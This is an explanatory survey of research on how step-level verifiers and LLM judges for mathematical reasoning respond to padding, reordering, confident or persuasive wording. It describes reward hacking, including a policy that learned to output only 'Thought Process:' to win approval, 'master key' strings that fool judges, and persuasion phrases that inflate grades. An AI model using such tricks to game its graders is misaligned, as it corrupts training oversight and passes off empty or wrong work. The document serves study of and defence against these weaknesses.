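# Robustness of step-level verifiers to irrelevant or misleading context

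## What is a step-level verifier, and what would make one robust?

A step-level verifier is a model that scores each step of a written solution by estimating whether the step is sound. The solution usually comes from a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, most often on a mathematics problem. Developers use the scores to choose among several answers, to guide the language model as it writes, and to train it.

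All of this assumes that the score depends only on correctness. But a verifier is a neural network trained on examples, and its scores may also depend on length, irrelevant facts or confident wording. A verifier with such a weakness will choose worse answers, and a model trained on its scores can learn to produce whatever raises them without reasoning more correctly.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer alone, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems from GSM8K. The difference was small. When a verifier helped choose among 96 sampled solutions, final answers were wrong 14.1% of the time with step feedback and 14.8% without it. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step with step feedback and 4.4% without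 it, a gap much smaller than the disagreement between annotators. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage on competition problems from MATH. Choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, its step-level verifier picked a right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a verifier that judged whole solutions. Lightman and colleagues also released PRM800K, a set of some 800,000 human judgements of single steps, which later teams still use for training.

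### How a verifier scores a step

Suppose Maya buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? A solution might have two steps: "4 pens cost 12 dollars" and "20 − 12 = 8, so the change is 8 dollars".

A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to give each step of a solution a score, given the question and the steps so far. Write q for the question and s_1, …, s_i for the steps up to the newest one. Then

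r_i = PRM(q, s_1, …, s_i)

is the score of step i, usually a number between 0 and 1. In the version that Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, describe, a special marker follows every step. At each marker the model assigns probabilities to the words "Yes" and "No", and the share that goes to "Yes" is the score. Other PRMs swap the layer that predicts words for a small layer that puts out a number.

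The underlying language model is causal, so its computation at any point in the text uses only the text up to that point. An edit to step 2 can therefore change the scores of step 2 and later steps, but not the score of step 1. A causal PRM also has to score a step before its purpose is clear. "Note that 4 × 3 = 3 × 4" might begin an argument or be filler, and the two cases look the same when the step is scored.

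What counts as a step is a convention too. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) split solutions at blank lines, as many teams do. Adding or removing a blank line can therefore change the number of steps even if the words stay the same.

### What the score estimates

Two PRMs with the same types of input and output can estimate different things. One may estimate the probability that step i is correct, and the other the probability that the solution, continued from step i, will reach the right answer. Researchers often call the second kind a value model, but Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that the literature uses "PRM" for both. The two probabilities can easily differ. If a step contains a slip that a capable writer would soon notice and repair, the step is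 wrong but the chance of a right answer stays high. A step can also be correct but follow an approach that doesn't work, which makes a right answer less likely.

A PRM's labels determine which of the two it learns. Uesato and colleagues showed human annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move that the solution would have to undo to succeed. They counted every step before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. This gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. PRM800K's annotators could also label a step neutral, and Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when they scored solutions.

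Human marking is expensive, so many teams infer labels from sampled continuations. They cut the solution off after step i, have a language model finish it N times, and count the K attempts that reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues used N = 8. A "soft" label is the ratio K/N; their "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Both are rough. If each continuation has a one in ten chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of eight does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the hard label is "correct" more often than not. When the model repairs a mistake in its continuation, the wrong step gets a good label, which trains the verifier to tolerate wrong steps.

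*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests step-level verifiers on 3,400 solutions written by twelve open language models. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two Olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts marked the earliest error in each solution, and the verifier has to identify that step or declare the solution free of errors. A process reward model (PRM) gives only scores, so evaluators pick the first step that scores below a threshold, which is 0.5 in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). The main metric, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so it is low if either accuracy is low. For example, one PRM trained on continuation labels passed 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4% of the errors, for an F1 of 7.7.

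Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on three kinds of step labels. Human labels on 264,000 samples from PRM800K gave an average F1 of 56.5. On a set of 860,000 samples, labels from a large language model that checked each step gave 46.5, and continuation labels gave 40.1. The order reversed when the same PRMs chose the best of eight answers, with accuracies of 64.9% for human labels, 65.3% for model labels and 65.9% for continuation labels. These gaps are small, but the reversal makes sense because choosing answers tests only whether the final answer is right, and a PRM that predicts final answers can choose well while overlooking bad steps.

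### LLM judges and outcome rewards

A step-level verifier can be an LLM judge instead of a PRM. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or its reasoning. It typically receives the whole solution and writes comments before its verdict, so later steps can affect how it grades earlier ones. Judges can be very good at grading steps. On ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues measured an F1 of 87.9 for o1-mini and 61.9 for GPT-4o, both OpenAI models from 2024. Their own best 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 73.5, and an older open PRM, Math-Shepherd, reached 31.5. Judges and PRMs are becoming less distinct, though. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys a growing family of generative PRMs, which learn to write a critique of a step before they score it.

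An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In the pen problem, it is 1 for "8 dollars" and 0 for anything else. When a program computes the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution, padding and tone cannot affect it. But it also misses bad reasoning that leads to a right answer. Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that had the right answer, and in 51.8% of those on Omni-MATH. PRMs can catch such steps in principle, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a PRM is a learned verifier, so it brings back the vulnerability to gaming that exact answer checks had removed.

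### From step scores to decisions

Most uses of a step-level verifier require a single score per solution, so an aggregation rule combines the step scores into one number. Suppose a three-step solution gets the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3.

| Rule | Calculation | Solution score |
|---|---|---|
| Last | score of the final step | 0.3 |
| Minimum | lowest score | 0.3 |
| Mean | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 3 | 0.67 |
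| Sum | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 | 2.0 |

Some teams multiply the scores instead, which gives 0.22 here. Like the minimum, the product is low if any single step scores badly. The choice affects robustness because adding a step with a score of 0.9 would raise the mean to 0.73 but leave the minimum unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues found that the last score works best for PRMs trained on continuations, because it already reflects the whole solution, while the product or minimum suits PRMs trained on human or model judgements of steps. They also found that, in four open PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step, which normally holds the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. For those solutions, using the minimum is close to checking the answer rather than the process.

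The simplest use of the aggregated score is best-of-N selection, which samples N complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. A bias in the verifier does harm here only if it changes which solution scores highest. In search, the verifier scores unfinished solutions. Beam search, for example, extends a few high-scoring partial solutions and discards the rest, so an overrated step can cause it to discard a better line of reasoning before that line is complete.

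Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy, the model that writes the solutions, so that high-scoring solutions become more likely. In an early version of this, Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for each next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and trained the policy on the resulting solutions.

A common method now is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of answers to the same question and each answer's reward counts only relative to the others. Liu and colleagues give the calculation as

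A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where R_i is the reward of answer i. Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can greatly amplify a flawed verifier's small errors. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong, and a PRM scores them 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.34, with the last one higher only because its tone is firmer. The mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation is about 0.017, so the first three get −0.58 each after normalization and the firm one gets +1.73. Training then strongly favours a firm tone because of a 0.04 difference in score. An outcome reward would give all four answers 0 and so favour none of them.

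When such pushes add up, they lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the score it is trained on while the true objective stagnates or falls. *VeriGate* (2026) attributes the problem to imperfect labels and to a mismatch between the solutions a PRM learned from and those it later scores. Liu and colleagues report policies that write many correct but needless steps, and others that write hardly any steps. According to Gadetsky and colleagues, researchers generally regard reward hacking as inevitable when training relies on PRM scores alone.

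### Two demands on a robust verifier

A robust verifier has to meet two demands. The first is invariance: a label-preserving edit, which changes a solution but leaves its correctness as it was, should leave the score about where it was. Sensitivity is the other. A label-changing edit, which makes correct reasoning wrong or irrelevant, should lower the score, and by enough to affect the decision that depends on it. With S for the solution score, s for a correct solution, e for a label-preserving edit and d for a label-changing one:

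S(q, e(s)) ≈ S(q, s) and S(q, d(s)) < S(q, s)

Invariance and sensitivity are each trivial to satisfy alone. A verifier that gives 0.5 to everything is perfectly invariant, and one that marks down any altered text is perfectly sensitive, so testing one property is of little use without testing the other. ProcessBench comes closer to testing sensitivity, because it measures whether a verifier can find errors that models really made. But it doesn't pair each solution with an edited version, so a verifier can get a good F1 even if its scores swing when the wording changes. Among the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues list, reWordBench tests the invariance of whole-answer reward models by rewriting inputs without changing their meaning, and PRM-BiasBench applies controlled changes to the input of PRMs.

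The misleading context that researchers have studied falls into four kinds. In the pen problem they might look like this:

| Kind | Example | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | "Note that 4 × 3 = 3 × 4." | Stay |
| Distractor | "The shop also sells notebooks at 5 dollars." | Stay |
| Confident wording | "It is beyond doubt that the pens cost 12 dollars." | Stay |
| Plausible wrong step | "She had 20 and bought 4, so 16 dollars remain." | Fall |

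It takes some care to tell which edits change the label. Confident wording doesn't affect whether a step is correct, so "it is beyond doubt that the change is 16 dollars" should score as badly as the plain version of the same wrong claim. Adding a distractor doesn't change the label as long as the solution ignores it. If the solution uses the distractor, for example by subtracting the price of an irrelevant notebook, the reasoning is wrong and the score should fall. Replacing a necessary step with a true remark also changes the label.

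How a verifier should behave also depends on what its score estimates. If the score estimates the chance of a correct final answer, it may rightly stay high after a mistake that is easy to fix, but a verifier that is supposed to judge steps fails if its score stays high after the same mistake.

Padding is a difficult case because labelling rules often allow it. The labelling guide for *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subjects besides mathematics, has a middle grade, "OK", for steps that are correct but redundant, and gives "Good job!" as an example. If the training labels count such steps as positive, the PRM has learned to give high scores to empty but true sentences. Lightman and colleagues kept neutral as a separate label in training and counted it as positive only when they scored solutions, but an empty sentence that the PRM recognises as neutral still gets a high score. Each step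 score is then consistent with the labelling rules, and padding causes a problem only when the aggregation rule adds or averages the scores.

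## Does a solution's score change when it is padded, reordered or worded confidently?

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, edited thousands of solutions in ways that should not affect their correctness, and compared the scores before and after. Adding or reordering steps changed many scores, while confident wording had much less effect. The most harmful edit varied between PRMs.

### How the test works

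The test uses 1,000 problems: 400 from MATH-500 (a sample of MATH), 400 from GSM8K, and 200 from *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark of step-level errors. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, wrote five solutions to each. To get enough wrong solutions, Shihab and colleagues had the same model corrupt half of them by changing one step near the middle (for example, flipping a sign) and carrying the error through to a wrong answer. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. Removing unreadable outputs and invalid edits left 4,687 solutions.

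They then made three kinds of edit. Padding inserts steps that restate earlier ones, such as "To summarise the progress so far, the pens cost 12 dollars." Reordering moves steps that don't depend on each other. For example, a solution that works out a = 2 × 3, then b = 5 − 1, and then a + b could work out b first. A dependency graph tracks where each quantity is defined, so that no step uses a quantity before it is defined. Confident wording starts every step with a phrase such as "Clearly," "Obviously," or "By definition."

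Shihab and colleagues scored the results with five PRMs of about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Math-Shepherd, Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, DeepSeek-Math-PRM and RLHFlow-PRM. For comparison, they prompted a small LLM judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to give each solution 1 if it had no errors and 0 otherwise.

Three graduate researchers checked whether the edits preserved correctness in 500 edited solutions, without knowing the type of edit or the scores. They rejected 3.6% of the restatement edits, 11.3% of the reorderings and 1.1% of the confident rewordings.

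### Two ways a score can go wrong

Let S be a solution's original score, S′ its score after the edit, and Y its correctness, which is 1 or 0. The first measure is the loss of correlation with correctness:

Δρ = ρ(S, Y) − ρ(S′, Y)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation across all solutions. A positive Δρ means that the scores separate right from wrong solutions less well than before. The other measure is the score-inflation rate, the share of solutions for which S′ > 1.1 × S, so that the score rose by more than 10%.

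The inflation rate and the correlation can change independently. If an edit multiplied every score by 1.2, the inflation rate would be 100%, but the correlation would stay the same because right and wrong solutions would keep their relative positions. If an edit lowered the scores of correct solutions towards those of wrong ones, the correlation would fall without any inflation. Inflation matters most when someone compares an edited solution with unedited ones or applies a fixed threshold. A loss of correlation matters even if every solution has the same edit.

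In the table below, each cell gives the correlation loss and then the inflation rate.

| Verifier | Original correlation | Restatements | Reordering | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 / 22.4% | 0.152 / 32.8% | 0.011 / 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 / 47.6% | 0.035 / 21.5% | 0.015 / 13.9% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 / 11.8% | 0.115 / 30.2% | 0.020 / 9.5% |
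| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 / 38.8% | 0.049 / 15.1% | 0.010 / 8.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 / 1.9% | −0.014 / 1.4% | 0.002 / 2.8% |
| LLM judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the highest correlation on unedited solutions, but restatements inflated almost half of its scores. Reordering did the most harm to Math-Shepherd and Skywork. Restatements cut Math-Shepherd's correlation by a third but lowered its average score by only 0.027, so a test of average scores alone would have missed the problem.

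RLHFlow-PRM looks robust because its scores hardly tracked correctness to begin with and so couldn't get much worse. The LLM judge performed decently at first and got only slightly worse. But it can only output 0 or 1, so a slight change in its assessment wouldn't show up.

Confident wording lowered no verifier's correlation by more than 0.02, but it inflated a non-negligible 13.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores. Some of the phrases also add meaning to the step. For example, "By definition, b = 5 − 1 = 4" gives a false reason for a true result, so a strict verifier could fairly mark it down. The test covers only stock phrases, so it provides little evidence about how LLM judges respond to real attempts at persuasion.

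### Why an extra step can raise the score

Shihab and colleagues used the mean of the step scores for every PRM, and much of the inflation may be simple arithmetic. Suppose a solution has k steps with a mean score of r, and an edit inserts m steps with a mean score of r_ins. If the original steps keep their scores, the new mean is

(k × r + m × r_ins) / (k + m)

and subtracting r gives

change = m / (k + m) × (r_ins − r)

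So the score rises whenever the inserted steps score above the solution's own average. Take the solution from the previous section with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and insert two restatements that score 0.95 each before the final step. The change is 2/5 × (0.95 − 0.67) = 0.11, and the mean goes from 0.67 to 0.78. That is a 17% rise, although the weak step is still there. Other aggregation rules respond very differently:

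| Rule | Before | After two restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Last | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 3.9 |

When step scores are averaged, padding helps weak solutions most. A solution that already averages 0.95 would gain nothing from these restatements, while a three-step solution that averages 0.5 would gain 0.18. In best-of-N selection, the padded solution with 0.78 would beat an unpadded correct one with 0.75. Short solutions also gain more than long ones, because the restatements make up a larger share of their steps, m / (k + m). Consistent with this, Shihab and colleagues found that restatements had a stronger effect on GSM8K, where solutions are shorter.

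High scores for restatements are unsurprising, since most restatements are true. But *PRMBench* reports that most open PRMs it tested have a clear bias towards high scores in general. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces this bias partly to the training labels. One wrong step makes a whole solution wrong, but many of its other steps can still be right, so step labels are positive far more often than solution labels.

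Using the mean step score as a training reward creates an incentive to pad solutions. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026), a policy trained with this reward on medical questions reached a reward close to 1, but its accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's.

The formula leaves something out, though, because inserted text can also change the scores of later steps. If r′ is the mean score of the original steps after the edit, the full change is

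m / (k + m) × (r_ins − r) + k / (k + m) × (r′ − r)

The left-hand part comes from averaging in new scores and the right-hand part from rescoring old ones. Rescoring can also change the score under the other rules. For example, if a restatement raises the weak step's score from 0.3 to 0.4, the minimum rises to 0.4. Shihab and colleagues attribute Math-Shepherd's slightly lower average to low scores for the restatements, but lower scores for the original steps would have the same effect.

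The loss of correlation has to come from differences between solutions, whether in length, in how the PRM scores their restatements, or in how it rescores the original steps. Averaging alone can't explain it, because if all solutions had the same number of steps and all restatements got the same score, padding would shrink every gap between solutions by the same factor and leave the correlation unchanged.

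Multiplying the step scores avoids rewarding padding but can reward leaving steps out, because removing any step that scores below 1 raises the product if the other scores stay the same. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how often this changes which solution ranks first, by replacing one solution in a pool of 32 with a copy of another, minus one step. Across seven scoring models and two benchmarks, the top choice changed on average 9.6 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean, which corrects the product for length. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the gap was only one or two points, and too few choices changed to be sure of a difference.

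### How much the results prove

The 47.6% figure is limited evidence about Qwen2.5-Math-PRM because it depends on how the step scores are aggregated. The model's developers, Zhang and colleagues, multiply the scores, while *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) takes the minimum because the model is meant to find the first error. Gadetsky and colleagues list the last score, the product and the minimum as the common rules, but not the mean. If the existing steps keep their scores, adding a step cannot raise the product or the minimum. Much of the inflation might therefore disappear under either rule, but Shihab and colleagues didn't test that.

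The mean is still a reasonable choice for ordinary solutions. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to pick answers on MATH-500 and got accuracies of 87.4% with the minimum, 87.6% with the last score and 87.8% with the mean. A developer who compared the rules on unedited solutions would have no reason to avoid the mean and would discover its weakness only after someone padded the solutions.

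The inflation rate also depends heavily on where a score starts. A rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts as inflation, though it would rarely change a decision. A solution that starts above 0.91 can never count, because a 10% rise would take it past 1. A PRM that gives mostly low scores can therefore have a higher inflation rate than one that gives mostly high scores, even if the edit raises both models' scores by the same amount. The rate ignores falling scores too, so an edit that raised and lowered scores at random would still produce an inflation rate above zero.

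The reordering results are harder to interpret. Reviewers rejected 11.3% of the reorderings they saw, which would be about 565 in 5,000 if the sample was representative. Shihab and colleagues removed only 313 solutions for any reason, so a fair number of invalid reorderings probably remain. A PRM should lower the score when a reordering breaks the argument, but the test would count this as an error if the final answer stayed correct. Some reorderings also moved the step that the PRM had scored highest to the front or back, so different PRMs may have received different edits, which makes them harder to compare.

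Even a perfect verifier could fail this part of the test if its scores estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose the chance is 0.5 until the solution contains a key insight and 0.9 afterwards. With the insight in step 2 of 3, the scores are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and the mean is 0.77. If the insight comes first, all three scores are 0.9, and so is the mean. The mean rises by 17% even though every score is accurate, while the last score is 0.9 in both cases. Math-Shepherd and Skywork, the two PRMs that reordering affected most, both estimate the chance of success, which may be part of the reason.

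It can't be the whole reason, because a plot of Math-Shepherd's scores shows a more worrying pattern. Shihab and colleagues describe the effect of reordering as noise unrelated to correctness. Such noise would multiply the correlation by

σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_η²)

where σ_S is the spread of the original scores and σ_η that of the noise. But in the plot, wrong solutions drift towards higher scores while correct ones mostly stay in place. A change that favours wrong solutions is not unrelated to correctness, and it is worse than noise.

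Shihab and colleagues also added neutral filler to check that the harm came from their particular edits. The filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.012 ± 0.005, which they call statistically insignificant. But if the ± marks a 95% interval, as it does for their main results, the interval excludes zero and the effect is real but small, about a tenth of the effect of restatements. Confident wording had about the same effect on this PRM as filler did (0.011 ± 0.004), so there is no sign that it affects Math-Shepherd more than neutral filler does.

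### Three attempts to detect the edits

Shihab and colleagues tried three simple defences on Math-Shepherd. They report the AUROC of each, the chance that a detector ranks a random edited solution as more suspicious than a random unedited one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The best result, 0.72, came from combining the PRM with the LLM judge. This defence takes the lower of the two scores for the edited solution and flags the solution if that score is more than 10% above the PRM's score for the original. It caught 19% of the restatement edits and 34% of the reorderings, and wrongly flagged 5 to 6% of unedited solutions. It can't do much better, because it only flags solutions whose PRM score rose by more than 10%, and in the main test those made up 22.4% of the restatements and 32.8% of the reorderings.

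Another defence subtracts 0.02 from the score for every step and then checks for the same 10% rise. Its AUROC was 0.63. Shihab and colleagues say that it cannot handle reordering, which leaves the number of steps unchanged, but in their results it caught 22% of reorderings and only 13% of restatement edits. This is probably because it still detects large rises in the PRM's score, whatever the cause.

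Conformal abstention, which compares a new score with the scores of 1,000 unedited solutions, caught none of the edits and had an AUROC of 0.53. Shihab and colleagues say this is because the edited solutions still score within the normal range. However, their formula flags only unusually low scores, so it could not have caught an inflated score, however high.

A more basic problem is that the two defences that caught anything need the original solution's score. In real use, a verifier is given only one version, and anyone who had the original could score that instead.

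### Do longer steps score higher?

Padding can also go inside a step. Reward models that judge whole answers were already known to have a length bias. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted 4,000 answers from a language model and found a strong correlation between length and score. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same bias in PRMs. It kept the number of steps the same but lengthened them, either by repeating their text or by having DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, rewrite them with more words. The same PRM tended to give the longer versions higher scores, although people who checked 300 of the rewritten pairs found that 95.3% had kept their meaning.

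Zheng, Zhu and colleagues present this as the first evidence of length bias in PRMs, but Liu, Gao and colleagues had reported a related effect earlier in 2025. In their searches with the same policy and budget, one RLHFlow PRM led to nearly twice as much text as another. The PRM that led to more text had been trained on longer solutions, which averaged 333 tokens (word pieces) compared with 237 for the other PRM. In one example, the other PRM gave high scores to short, wrong answers. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the training data, and a correction that always favours short steps could be wrong for some PRMs.

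CoLD's correction starts from a causal argument. The text of a step determines both its correctness and its length, and both can influence the score, but only the influence of correctness is legitimate. To isolate it, one would take the PRM's score and subtract the score that a step of the same length would get with its correctness removed:

effect of correctness = score(correctness, length) − score(no correctness, length)

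Nobody can write a step that has a length but no content, so CoLD has to approximate the subtracted score. It uses a bias estimator, a small language model that reads the step after random noise has scrambled its tokens. The noise, an idea from *Loose lips sink ships*, should blur the meaning but leave the length intact. Training pushes the estimator's output to correlate with length. In the full version, it also pushes the PRM's own scores not to. The corrected score is

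r* = σ(b) × r − c × σ(b) − α × ℓ

Here r is the PRM's score, σ(b) is the estimator's output mapped to a value between 0 and 1, ℓ is the length of the step, and c and α set the strength of the correction.

The first two terms combine to σ(b) × (r − c). With c = 1.1, a value that generally worked well, r − c is always negative, so a larger bias estimate always lowers the score. For a step with r = 0.9, the combined term goes from −0.10 to −0.16 as σ(b) rises from 0.5 to 0.8. But on solutions from one of the language models, c = 0.7 worked best. With that value, a larger bias estimate would raise the same step's score, although under the causal argument it should lower it. The correction may therefore work in practice, but not always for the reason given.

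Zheng, Zhu and colleagues tested the method by using PRMs to choose among 16 solutions per problem, 8 originals and 8 lengthened copies, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. On MATH500 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the full method raised accuracy from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the chosen solutions were 44% shorter. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 73.8%. The gains were smaller, 0.2 to 1.9 points, when two weaker models wrote the solutions.

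Some of the reduction in length comes from the design of the test. Half of the candidates are lengthened copies, so a PRM can choose much shorter solutions just by picking the original over its copy. Accuracy is better evidence. A copy normally has the same answer as its original, so to improve accuracy, the correction must change which of the original solutions ranks first.

A plain length penalty shortened the chosen solutions by 11% but left accuracy on the same MATH500 set at 44.8%, so the bias estimator seems to help. When the penalty strength α was a thousand times its best setting, the full method's accuracy fell to 38.8%. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues also added the estimator and the penalty to existing PRMs without retraining them. Accuracy rose from 45.0% to 49.0% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on Llama's MATH500 solutions, but fell from 43.2% to 42.0% with EurusPRM, another open PRM, on a weaker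 model's MATH500 solutions.

The correction doesn't appear to make a PRM worse at finding errors. On ProcessBench, the corrected PRM reached an average F1 of 60.9, compared with 56.5 for a PRM that Zhang and colleagues had trained on the same human labels.

### Extra words and extra steps

Tiwari and colleagues found that rephrasing steps or making them wordier barely changed the scores given by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. This result is compatible with the 47.6% inflation rate for the same Qwen model.

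Padding a step with extra words doesn't add a score, so the solution's mean score stays the same if the PRM ignores those words. Adding a step can change the mean even if the PRM scores that step perfectly, because the mean then includes the new score.

Adding a blank line can raise a solution's mean score even when the wording stays the same and the PRM scores every step correctly. In the earlier example, the steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, for a mean of 0.67. If a true but useless remark is added to the end of the first step and doesn't change that step's score, the mean stays at 0.67. If a blank line before the remark makes it a separate step with a score of 0.95, the mean rises to 0.74. This is an increase of just over 10%, so the solution counts as inflated.

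A correction for step length, such as CoLD's, would do little about this because the added step is short. Taking the minimum step score would work better, since it gives 0.3 with or without the blank line, provided the remark doesn't change the scores of later steps.

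## Are language models that grade reasoning swayed by confident or persuasive wording?

Yes, but how much they are swayed depends heavily on the wording and the judge. A confident tone alone has fairly little effect. Fake endorsements and explanations that merely sound right can change many verdicts, and some judges accept answers that contain nothing.

Almost all of this evidence comes from LLM judges that grade whole answers. Among these studies, only *C2-Faith* (2026) had a judge grade single steps, and it is unclear how well the other results apply to grading steps. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that checking a chain of reasoning is harder than checking an answer, so a judge that struggles with answers is unlikely to do well on reasoning. But a single step makes a smaller claim than a whole solution, and a judge can check a step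 such as "20 − 12 = 8" without trusting anything else in the text.

### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took up to 100 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write a solution to each problem with a deliberate error. Fourteen LLM judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive language.

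The table shows the average change in score over the six benchmarks for four of the judges.

| Technique | What the added text claims | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved such reasoning before | +2.4% | +4.0% | +4.9% | +1.7% |
| Reciprocity | The writer made an effort that the score should reflect | +2.1% | +2.6% | +2.6% | +1.6% |
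| Identity | A judge that values logic will naturally agree | +1.5% | +1.1% | +4.6% | 0.0% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert validated the solution | +1.4% | +0.9% | +4.6% | −1.0% |
| Majority | About 93% of people agree with it | +1.4% | −0.4% | +0.6% | −4.5% |
| Flattery | The judge has the expertise to see the point | +1.1% | +0.9% | +0.5% | −1.1% |
| Pity | The writer worked under hard circumstances | +0.8% | −1.7% | −1.2% | −1.8% |

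Appeals to consistency and reciprocity raised the average scores of all four judges. Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge is vulnerable, but GPT-4o was vulnerable to only a few techniques, and its scores fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark. They also average each technique's effect over only the cases where the score rose. This gives the majority claim an effect of +1.4%, although it failed to raise scores in 13 of 24 cases.

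The changes are also small. The largest for a single technique was 8%, which raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on 40 competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19. The judges' leniency is a bigger problem. Without any persuasion, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these wrong solutions an average of 4.1 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them 3.0. Some credit may be fair, since a solution with one slip can be mostly right.

Combining two techniques had a stronger effect. Consistency and identity together raised Qwen2.5-14B's scores by 5.8 to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark. Larger judges were not reliably more robust. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 raised its scores more often than the 8-billion-parameter one.

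In a pairwise test, Qwen2.5-14B compared two solutions, A and B, to each of 100 MATH problems. Adding an appeal to consistency to A raised its win rate from 36% to 42%. B's win rate hardly changed, going from 41% to 40.5%, while ties fell from 23% to 17.5%, so the appeal seems mostly to have turned ties into wins for A. Of the six persuasion techniques with published figures, five helped A and one, an appeal to pity, slightly hurt it.

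Hwang and colleagues also instructed this judge to ignore attempts at persuasion. This partly reduced the effects of consistency and pity but didn't help against identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason before scoring tended to make it more susceptible to persuasion, because it often included the persuasive claims in its justification.

### Judges that accept "Thought process:" as an answer

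A policy can find such weaknesses on its own during training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy on 30,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and the policy received a reward of 1 if the judge decided that the two answers matched and 0 if not. Comparing two answers should be easier than judging one without a reference.

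During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's outputs consisted of nothing but "Thought Process:", and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of the outputs, although they answered nothing. (Policies trained on PRM scores can also learn to write almost nothing.)

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such "master keys" on more than 18,000 questions from five benchmarks. The keys were a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openers, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of them answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive.

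| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained as a judge) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (the proposed defence) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The averages combine benchmarks with very different results. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems but never on a set of questions from many subjects.

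Larger judges often had higher false-positive rates. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the rate was low at 0.5 billion parameters, rose at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model was still a poor judge, because its verdicts hardly agreed with those of human graders.

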